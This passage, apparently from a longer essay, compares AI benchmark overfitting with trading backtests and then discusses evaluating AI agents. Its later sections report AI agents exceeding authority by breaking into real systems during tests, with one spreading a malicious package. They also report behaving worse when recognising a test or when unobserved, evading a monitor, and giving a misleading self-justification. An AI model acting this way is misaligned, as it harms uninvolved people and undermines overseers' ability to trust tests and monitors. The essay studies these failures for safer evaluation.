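Kaggle's prediction contests avoid the problem of harder images because Kaggle splits each test set in two, usually at random. The public part provides scores throughout the contest, and the private part decides the winner at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

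The contests showed little overfitting. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was within two points, and either score was about equally likely to be higher. Five contests had larger gaps, but four of those had very small test sets or data from only a few people, and the fifth had not split its data randomly. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four most popular accuracy contests, the gap reached about one point. Those submissions had larger gaps than chance predicts more often than teams' first submissions did, so some mild overfitting probably occurred.

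Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank because many contestants have nearly equal scores, so tiny amounts of noise can reorder them. They suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) warns that contestants can easily overfit public leaderboards, and illustrates this with the contests that had the largest gaps. Because those contests were chosen for their gaps, they show that overfitting can happen but not how often it does.

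Kaggle may also be a favourable case, because contestants know that the private score decides the prize and so have a reason not to overfit to the public score. A company that advertises its place on a public leaderboard doesn't have that reason.

### Why these tests held up better than backtests

The image classifiers' old scores closely predicted their new ones, whereas the backtested Sharpe ratios of Quantopian's trading algorithms explained less than 2.5% of the variation in their later performance. Much of the difference arises because benchmarks provide more data relative to the real differences between candidates. Suppose that agents' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. With 10,000 tasks, the noise in each measured rate is about a tenth of that. For strategies whose true Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the earlier illustration, a backtest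 would need about 1,150 years of data to reduce the noise to a tenth of the standard deviation.

Developers can also score many models reliably on a large test set. Mania and colleagues calculate that about 257,000 models, all fixed in advance, could be scored on a test set the size of ImageNet's with a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for the similarity between models roughly quadruples that number. The guarantee doesn't apply when developers use each result to design the next model, although similarity helps in that case too.

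A trading signal can also weaken as traders use it, whereas a thousand image classifiers can recognise the same dog without making it harder to recognise.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The clearest case of hidden selection is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users see answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into an Arena score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Readers of the leaderboard couldn't see these private tests, just as investors can't see how many backtests are behind a bank's product.

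Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model to see what selection alone could do. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not surprising. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above its true level. The paper also simulated the gain from selection, but its figures are inconsistent: about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Both figures include real differences in quality between the simulated versions.

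Choosing the better of two different versions doesn't in itself distort the score. Two versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, and some of that gap probably reflected a real difference between them. The part due to luck inflates the published score only if votes from the private test count towards it. Starting a new count after the company chooses a version would remove that inflation, and the same remedy applies to funds that companies incubate privately.

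Private testing also gave companies more of the users' questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. That gain would persist in new Arena votes, so correcting for luck would not remove it, even though it is weak evidence of the model's general ability. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

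### Test questions in training data

Benchmark contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers enter a model's training data. It resembles look-ahead more than selection, because it can inflate a score even if the developer tried only one model.

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of coding agents. In each of its 500 tasks, drawn from open-source projects, the agent must fix a reported problem so that the code passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports checks for memorised tasks in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model could sometimes reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini did so from little more than a task's identification number.

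OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as the name of a particular function. The flawed tasks, about 82 in all, were nearly impossible and made up 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points contamination had added, but it stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

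OpenAI retracted that recommendation less than five months later, on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. If the estimate is right, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, and models may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

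Contamination distorts a ranking less if it raises every model's score equally. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 public models and found that it mostly did. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), rewording the questions changed models' accuracy but largely preserved their order. Both results resemble the ImageNet replication, where scores fell but the models kept their order.

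Newer models may not fit this pattern. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave models a few questions from a test and checked whether they would write out others from the same test. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, with their solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. A model that can recite an answer might have solved the problem without memorizing it, so these percentages don't measure how much the scores are inflated. But with a difference that large, it would be risky to assume that contamination helped both models equally.

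### Rankings adjusted for luck

Several researchers have now brought corrections like those for backtests to AI rankings. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, use a bootstrap similar to White's Reality Check. They draw m tasks at random from a benchmark's N, with repeats allowed, rank all the models again and record how far the new winner's score on the drawn tasks exceeds its score on the full test. Averaging over thousands of draws and rescaling gives the adjustment:

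$$\text{adjustment} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}} \times \text{average}\left(\text{winner's score on the draw} - \text{its score on all } N \text{ tasks}\right).$$

For SWE-bench Verified, m is 268. Like White's test, the method allows for the similarity between models.

Two of the benchmark's 173 entries tied for first at 79.2%. The adjustment lowers their scores by only 0.9 points. The expected inflation would have been about 4.9 points if all 173 entries had been independent and equally good, but most were too weak to win by luck, and the strong ones tended to solve the same tasks.

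An adjustment of 0.9 points still matters when scores are close. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025 were smaller than that. Xu and colleagues put 13 models in a leading group whose order can't be determined from the test. Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it was above 3 points on the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Halving the adjustment takes about four times as many tasks.

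Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. The method reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, so contaminated questions and unreported model versions would add to the inflation.

Developers also select among prompts, often using the same questions to choose a prompt and to report its score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions. In their four sets of experiments, the best prompt's score exceeded their reference score by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points. This gap probably overstates the effect of luck, because the reference gives nearly equal weight to every prompt on the shortlist and the gap therefore includes any real advantage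 of the best one. When they repeatedly chose a prompt on half the questions and scored it on the other half, the result was only 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when they chose and scored it on the same questions. *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain* (2026) links this kind of correction directly to the deflated Sharpe ratio.

### Different scores from identical agents

An agent can also get a different score each time it takes the same test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, software and settings ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the models to always pick the most likely next word didn't remove the variation, because small differences in computation changed an early step and the runs then diverged.

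A typical standard deviation was about 1.5 points. A developer who ran an agent ten times and reported the best run would therefore gain about 2.3 points without changing anything. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of δ points at the 5% level, a developer needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 1.5}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each version. That gives 9 runs for a 2-point gain and 36 for a 1-point gain, the same figures that *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) quotes from Bjarnason and colleagues' analysis.

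Averaging repeated runs removes only part of the error in a score. For an agent that solves about a third of 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs accounts for roughly half the variance of a single score. The other half comes from which tasks are in the test, and rerunning them doesn't reduce it.

Rankings can stay the same despite this noise if the agents' scores are far enough apart. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tested eight agents three times on making software faster. Their scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points, but the same agents finished first, second and last each time, and only agents with similar scores changed places.

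### Where the trading result carries over

The shrinkage formula for backtests also estimates how much of an AI system's lead is likely to be real. The table gives the share of a system's lead over the group average that should remain on new tasks, assuming success rates near 60% and independent luck.

| Standard deviation of true success rates | 100 tasks | 500 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
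| 2 points, such as versions of one agent | 14% | 45% | 94% |
| 10 points, such as models of different generations | 81% | 95% | over 99% |

Selection is mostly a minor concern when comparing different generations of models, even with only a few hundred tasks. Contamination and faulty tests are bigger concerns there. But someone choosing between versions of one agent on 100 tasks has much the same selection problem as a trader. If the versions are as similar to one another as the image classifiers were, the 14% rises to about 30%, close to the 31% in the earlier illustration of a five-year backtest.

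Developers make that second kind of choice all the time when they adjust prompts, tools and settings and keep whatever scores best. The number of attempts can be very large. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of ARC Prize, a reasoning contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. If 10,000 independent agents with a true success rate of 60% took such a test, the best would score about 78%. Real entries are far from independent or equally good, so the actual inflation was probably much smaller. Keeping the tasks secret does nothing to prevent this inflation.

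## Judging AI agents before giving them real authority

Even when luck and leaked answers play no part in a benchmark score, it measures only how an agent does on the benchmark. Anyone who plans to give an agent a budget, access to a computer network or a part in treating patients needs to know how it will act in that role. Researchers have compared tests with real use in software and in shopkeeping. Agents did worse in real use in both, and overfitting doesn't seem to be the main reason in either case.

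### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified accepts any fix that passes its hidden tests, but a real project's maintainers may want more than that. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference by having four maintainers from three projects review 296 fixes written by five AI models. Of these fixes, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

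The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% scores 50%. On this scale, acceptance averaged 24 points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The average model passed the hidden tests on a bit more than half of the tasks, but maintainers would have accepted its work on only about a fifth of them, or about a third after the adjustment. That standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is about 7 points for 47 fixes. If the true figure were 7 points lower or higher, the gap would still be large, at roughly 20 or 27 points.

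Some of the rejected fixes were only untidy, but others broke other code or didn't solve the problem. Maintainers also reviewed fixes that had failed the hidden tests and found acceptable ones for only 1 of 27 problems, so the opposite error, failing an acceptable fix, was rare. Because the errors nearly always favor the agent, adding more tasks doesn't average them out. The closest equivalent in a backtest is leaving out trading costs.

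The models may still have been able to write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a fix after a reviewer's comments. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. It's also unclear whether the gap is growing. Automatic scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, but among the best models available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

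METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) covered much larger tasks, with human solutions averaging over 500 lines instead of 17. Researchers took one run by an AI agent on each of 18 tasks and checked by hand whether a project could use the result without much extra work. According to its summary, the code often worked but wasn't usable as it stood because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality.

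### The same business, simulated and real

Andon Labs, a company that gives AI agents businesses to run, built a simulated shop and then opened real ones. In the current simulation, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. The main score is an average over five runs. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported that Claude Opus 5 had finished a competitive version with the highest average balance, $11,182.

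The first real shop was a small fridge and some baskets in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops Claude. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month and lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, gave discount codes to customers who pressed for them and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that sold online for $15. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson said in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* that the biggest difference from the simulation was the human customers. In the simulation, the customers had been other AI bots.

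A second phase, described in Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up, also called *Project Vend*, went better. Newer models ran the shop, could always see what each item had cost, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely stopped, though this may be partly because staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts. Staff could still fool the agent, which announced that a colleague was now chief executive of the business after one employee made an unsupported claim about a vote.

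Andon has since tried harder businesses. Petersson (2026) reports in the conference talk *Vending-Bench* that a store run by Claude models in San Francisco took in $17,194 between March and June 2026, while the models' computing costs alone were $15,744. A café in Stockholm lost about $6,000 under Gemini 3.1 Pro, before fixed costs. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) found that the café had lost 93.8% of its starting money in under three months. That is about $26,000, so fixed costs such as rent probably explain most of the loss.

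These records don't precisely measure the gap between simulation and reality, because the real businesses had different costs and customers from the simulated one, and Andon changed models along the way. The closest comparison is Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest simulated balance in Petersson's talk and ran the San Francisco store for part of the period in which the store's bank balance fell by a third. But rent caused the largest drop, and Petersson doesn't blame the model for it.

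### Agents that can recognise a test

A trading rule computes the same signal from the same prices whether its orders are real or simulated, but a language model may act differently if its prompt contains signs of a test, such as messages that another AI obviously wrote. Petersson reports that in the simulated shop, Claude Fable 5 was considering a refund for a faulty item and wrote that it "could reasonably skip" paying, since the customers were part of the simulation.

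The size of the resulting error depends on how often the agent suspects a test. Let q be the share of test runs in which it does, $f_s$ its failure rate in those runs and $f_n$ its failure rate in the others. The test measures

$$f_{\text{test}} = q f_s + (1-q) f_n,$$

while the rate in real use should be close to $f_n$, if the agent rarely mistakes real work for a test. Suppose an agent suspects a test 80% of the time and fails in 2% of the runs where it doesn't. If it never fails when suspicious, the test shows a failure rate of 0.4%, a fifth of the real one. If it fails 10% of the time when suspicious, because it expects no consequences, the test shows 8.4%, about four times the real rate. Adding more test runs only makes the wrong figure more precise.

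### Tests that reached real systems

The most detailed measurements of this problem come from a series of accidents. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. Each test asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a mistake in an outside company's test setup had left the connection open.

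- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Its written reasoning acknowledged that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it.
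- An internal research model broke into an outside system, then stopped after concluding that the system was real. When researchers reran it from that point, it usually carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying to abandon the task and finding no way to do so.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute saw Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it access.

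Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. The September assessment withdrew that explanation. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs without the preceding history, and the copies identified the system as real much more often. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 wrote more about possible harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief in a simulation therefore can't fully explain its actions.

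Anthropic then rebuilt the situation in a simulation and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model's written reasoning treated the setting as fake in some way. Mythos 5 described the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and the computers as real but the people as bots or actors in the other 24%.

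It is hard to infer from these rates how often models would behave this way on the real internet, because the setting was simulated, as the models had concluded, and a second AI system was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The results do show that recognising a test can make a model behave worse. The more familiar worry is that a model will behave well only while someone is watching, and Anthropic found a hint of that too. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

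Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed a problem this severe. One reason may be Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One had extra training on tasks it could not properly complete, and was rewarded only for giving up honestly. The other did slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees also found it more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now considers that a mistake. The tests were too noisy to establish that the two versions behaved equally well, just as a short backtest can't establish that two strategies are equally good.

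Andon has tried to make tests harder for agents to recognise by copying everything an agent has experienced in a real business up to some point, then continuing in a simulation. Petersson reports that agents show far fewer signs of recognising the test, especially in the first few turns, although an agent could still recognise it without writing that it has.

Andon used the method after a Gemini agent running an internet radio station played a Nazi-era marching song at a listener's request. In 25 replays per model, Grok 4.3 played the song over 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time. Twenty-five refusals per model are good evidence that these two differ from Grok, but are compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%.

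### What a spotless record rules out

That 11% comes from a calculation that applies to any run of successes. If an agent fails with probability p on each independent test, it passes n tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with a spotless record, at 95% confidence, makes that probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

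An agent that fails just under 1% of the time could pass all 300 tests and still fail about 100 times in its first 10,000 real actions.

| Tests without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures in 10,000 actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The limit is an upper bound, so the true rate may be far lower. But it assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations the agent will face. If the tests leave out the dangerous ones, even 30,000 successes provide little evidence of how the agent will handle them.

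In its first review, Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A developer would need about 70,000 similar runs for a 95% chance of seeing one such run. Yet when researchers recreated the conditions (an impossible task and an open connection to what looked like the internet), Mythos 5 did serious harm in most runs. The failure was rare because the conditions were rare. Random testing would probably miss it, but someone who thinks of those conditions can find it with a handful of tests.

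### Forecasting failures from small tests

Counting only failures wastes information, because a model may pass a test that it came close to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer, even if it didn't produce one this time. This can be done by sampling many answers to the same query, or by calculating the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer.

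Most of the danger comes from the few riskiest queries, and a larger deployment will contain riskier ones. Let $p_n$ be the probability of a bad answer to a one-in-n query, meaning that only one query in n is at least that dangerous. Jones and colleagues convert it into a score and assume that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

$$-\ln(-\ln p_n) = c + d \ln n.$$

They fit c and d to the ten riskiest queries in the test, then extend the line. The assumption comes from the Gumbel distribution, which describes the worst of many queries here and earlier gave the expected best score among many worthless strategies.

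The risk can grow quickly. Suppose that in a made-up test of 1,000 queries, the one-in-100 query has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of producing a bad answer, and the one-in-1,000 query has a one-in-10,000 chance. Between the two, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the straight-line trend continues, −ln p falls by a third of its remaining value with every further tenfold increase in n.

| Query | −ln p | Chance of a bad answer | Source |
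|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | Test |
| One in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | Test |
| One in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| One in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |

The test would almost certainly have produced no bad answers, but someone who repeats the one dangerous query in 100,000 sixty times will probably get one. A deployment can also fail without any single dangerous query. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

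Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the right answer 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, but the large errors occurred mostly when the probabilities were tiny.

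They also forecast whether some setting would lead a model to choose an answer that gained it power or avoided a shutdown. When no test setting had made such an answer more likely than not, their forecasts of its highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points. The questions were multiple-choice, and the model might act differently with real tools.

The method's most important assumption is that test queries and real ones come from the same source. This assumption fails when an agent recognises tests or when attackers adjust their requests to the model. A smooth line also can't predict a failure that depends on a condition absent from the test, such as an internet connection that shouldn't be there. Each run in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, so sampling the same task thousands of times would be very expensive. So far, the method has strong support only for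 short answers to large numbers of similar questions.

### Where the comparison with trading breaks down

Investors mostly care about average return relative to risk, while a single rare failure can decide whether an agent is worth using. Suppose that each action by an agent saves its owner $2, but one in 10,000 causes $50,000 of damage. The agent then loses an average of $3 per action. A test of 300 actions has a 97% chance of containing no failure, in which case it will show an average gain of $2 per action.

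Strategies that earn steady gains and occasionally crash have the same problem. But an investor who buys a fund without borrowing can lose only the money invested, while an agent with network access can harm people who never agreed to the risk, such as the owners of the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package.

A trader also gets a profit figure every day. Separating skill from luck in that figure takes years, but a loss is hard to miss, whereas damage by an AI agent can stay hidden. Anthropic found the January 2026 incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 only in August, after its first search had missed it. One of the company's monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when given the model's reasoning, in which the model described everything as simulated, and about 50% when researchers removed that reasoning.

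Lost opportunities are even harder to see. Andon's staff asked the GPT agent at the Stockholm café to justify its opening hours. It replied that the hours were ideal because the café had never made a sale outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time.

Markets adapt to a profitable strategy, while many of an agent's tasks stay the same, so an ability that a test measures correctly may last much longer than a trading edge. But agents that deal with customers or attackers have a similar problem to traders, because these people can change their tactics to get what they want. Anthropic's employees, for example, moved from asking an AI shopkeeper for discounts to inventing votes and proposing a contract that US law forbids.

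Agents also change more often than investment products do. A bank typically can't alter a strategy's rules after launch, but Andon replaced Gemini, the model behind its café, while the business was running. A barista told Nextgov that the café's AI manager had become far more demanding about stock and sales since the switch. The months of experience with Gemini were only a weak guide to how its replacement would behave.

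### Applying the trading remedies to agents

Each of the main trading remedies has a reasonably close counterpart for agents, but researchers have tested some of them much more than others.

| Trading remedy | Counterpart for an AI agent | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Record every trial | Log every version, prompt and repeated run | Corrections for selection work on benchmark scores, but need a complete list of the candidates |
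| Holdout | Tests that played no part in building or choosing the agent | Anthropic's new tests revealed differences that its earlier checks had missed |
| Paper trading | Run the agent on realistic work without letting its output take effect | METR measured the 24-point gap in this way |
| Small real-money account | Give limited authority under review, then widen it | Andon's vending machines and Utah's prescribing pilot are examples, not tests of how well early results predict later ones |

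A log would need to include tests of behaviour as well as ability. Xu and colleagues' correction for benchmark winners requires information about the other candidates, and a correction would require the same if a developer released the best-behaved of many versions. People outside the company rarely see such records. Independent reviewers can see more. For example, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR has also agreed to investigate the four break-ins with access to transcripts and employees.

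An unseen test becomes weaker evidence with repeated use, as a trader's holdout data does. Anthropic wasn't tracking biased reasoning, its term for misreading evidence in favour of continuing a task, when it trained Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, so their low rates on its new test are fairly good out-of-sample evidence. Anthropic has now added scenarios based on the incidents to its standard pre-release checks. If developers adjust later models until they pass, passing will be weaker evidence of how those models behave in situations the tests don't cover.

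METR's maintainers reviewed code in private copies of their projects, so a bad fix could do no damage. The same approach works wherever a person can judge an agent's proposal before it takes effect. It works less well for long tasks, because the agent's later choices depend on the effects its earlier ones would have had. Paper trading has the same weakness when a real order would have moved the price. A trial that gives an agent no real authority must also be reliably isolated from the outside world. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were supposed to have no outside effects, but a single configuration error removed that protection.

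Giving an agent limited authority lets people see real consequences while they are still small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how staff checked nearly every customer conversation at the company's vending machines by hand, while other AI agents monitored the internal messages and actions that people had no time to review. The manual checks were possible because there were only a few machines.

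A pilot in Utah reduces human oversight of an AI prescriber in planned stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the state-approved pilot began on October 5, 2026. It lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

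By the earlier formula, if the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 without a serious error, the limit is about 0.6%, or 60 errors in 10,000 prescriptions. The reviews should catch common faults early but may miss rare ones. They also measure whether a physician agrees with the prescription, not whether it works, since the patient's skin may take weeks to respond. Physicians can also disagree with one another, much as METR's maintainers rejected a third of the fixes that their own projects had accepted.

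Once only a sample is under review, errors can accumulate before anyone sees one. If physicians check a random share s of prescriptions and recognise every error they see, the expected number of errors up to and including the first one they catch is

$$\frac{1}{s}.$$

With an illustrative share of 5%, that is 20 errors. A lower error rate spreads them over more time but doesn't change their number. How much harm they do depends on what the system can prescribe, and the short list of skin treatments probably protects against serious harm better than the reviews do.
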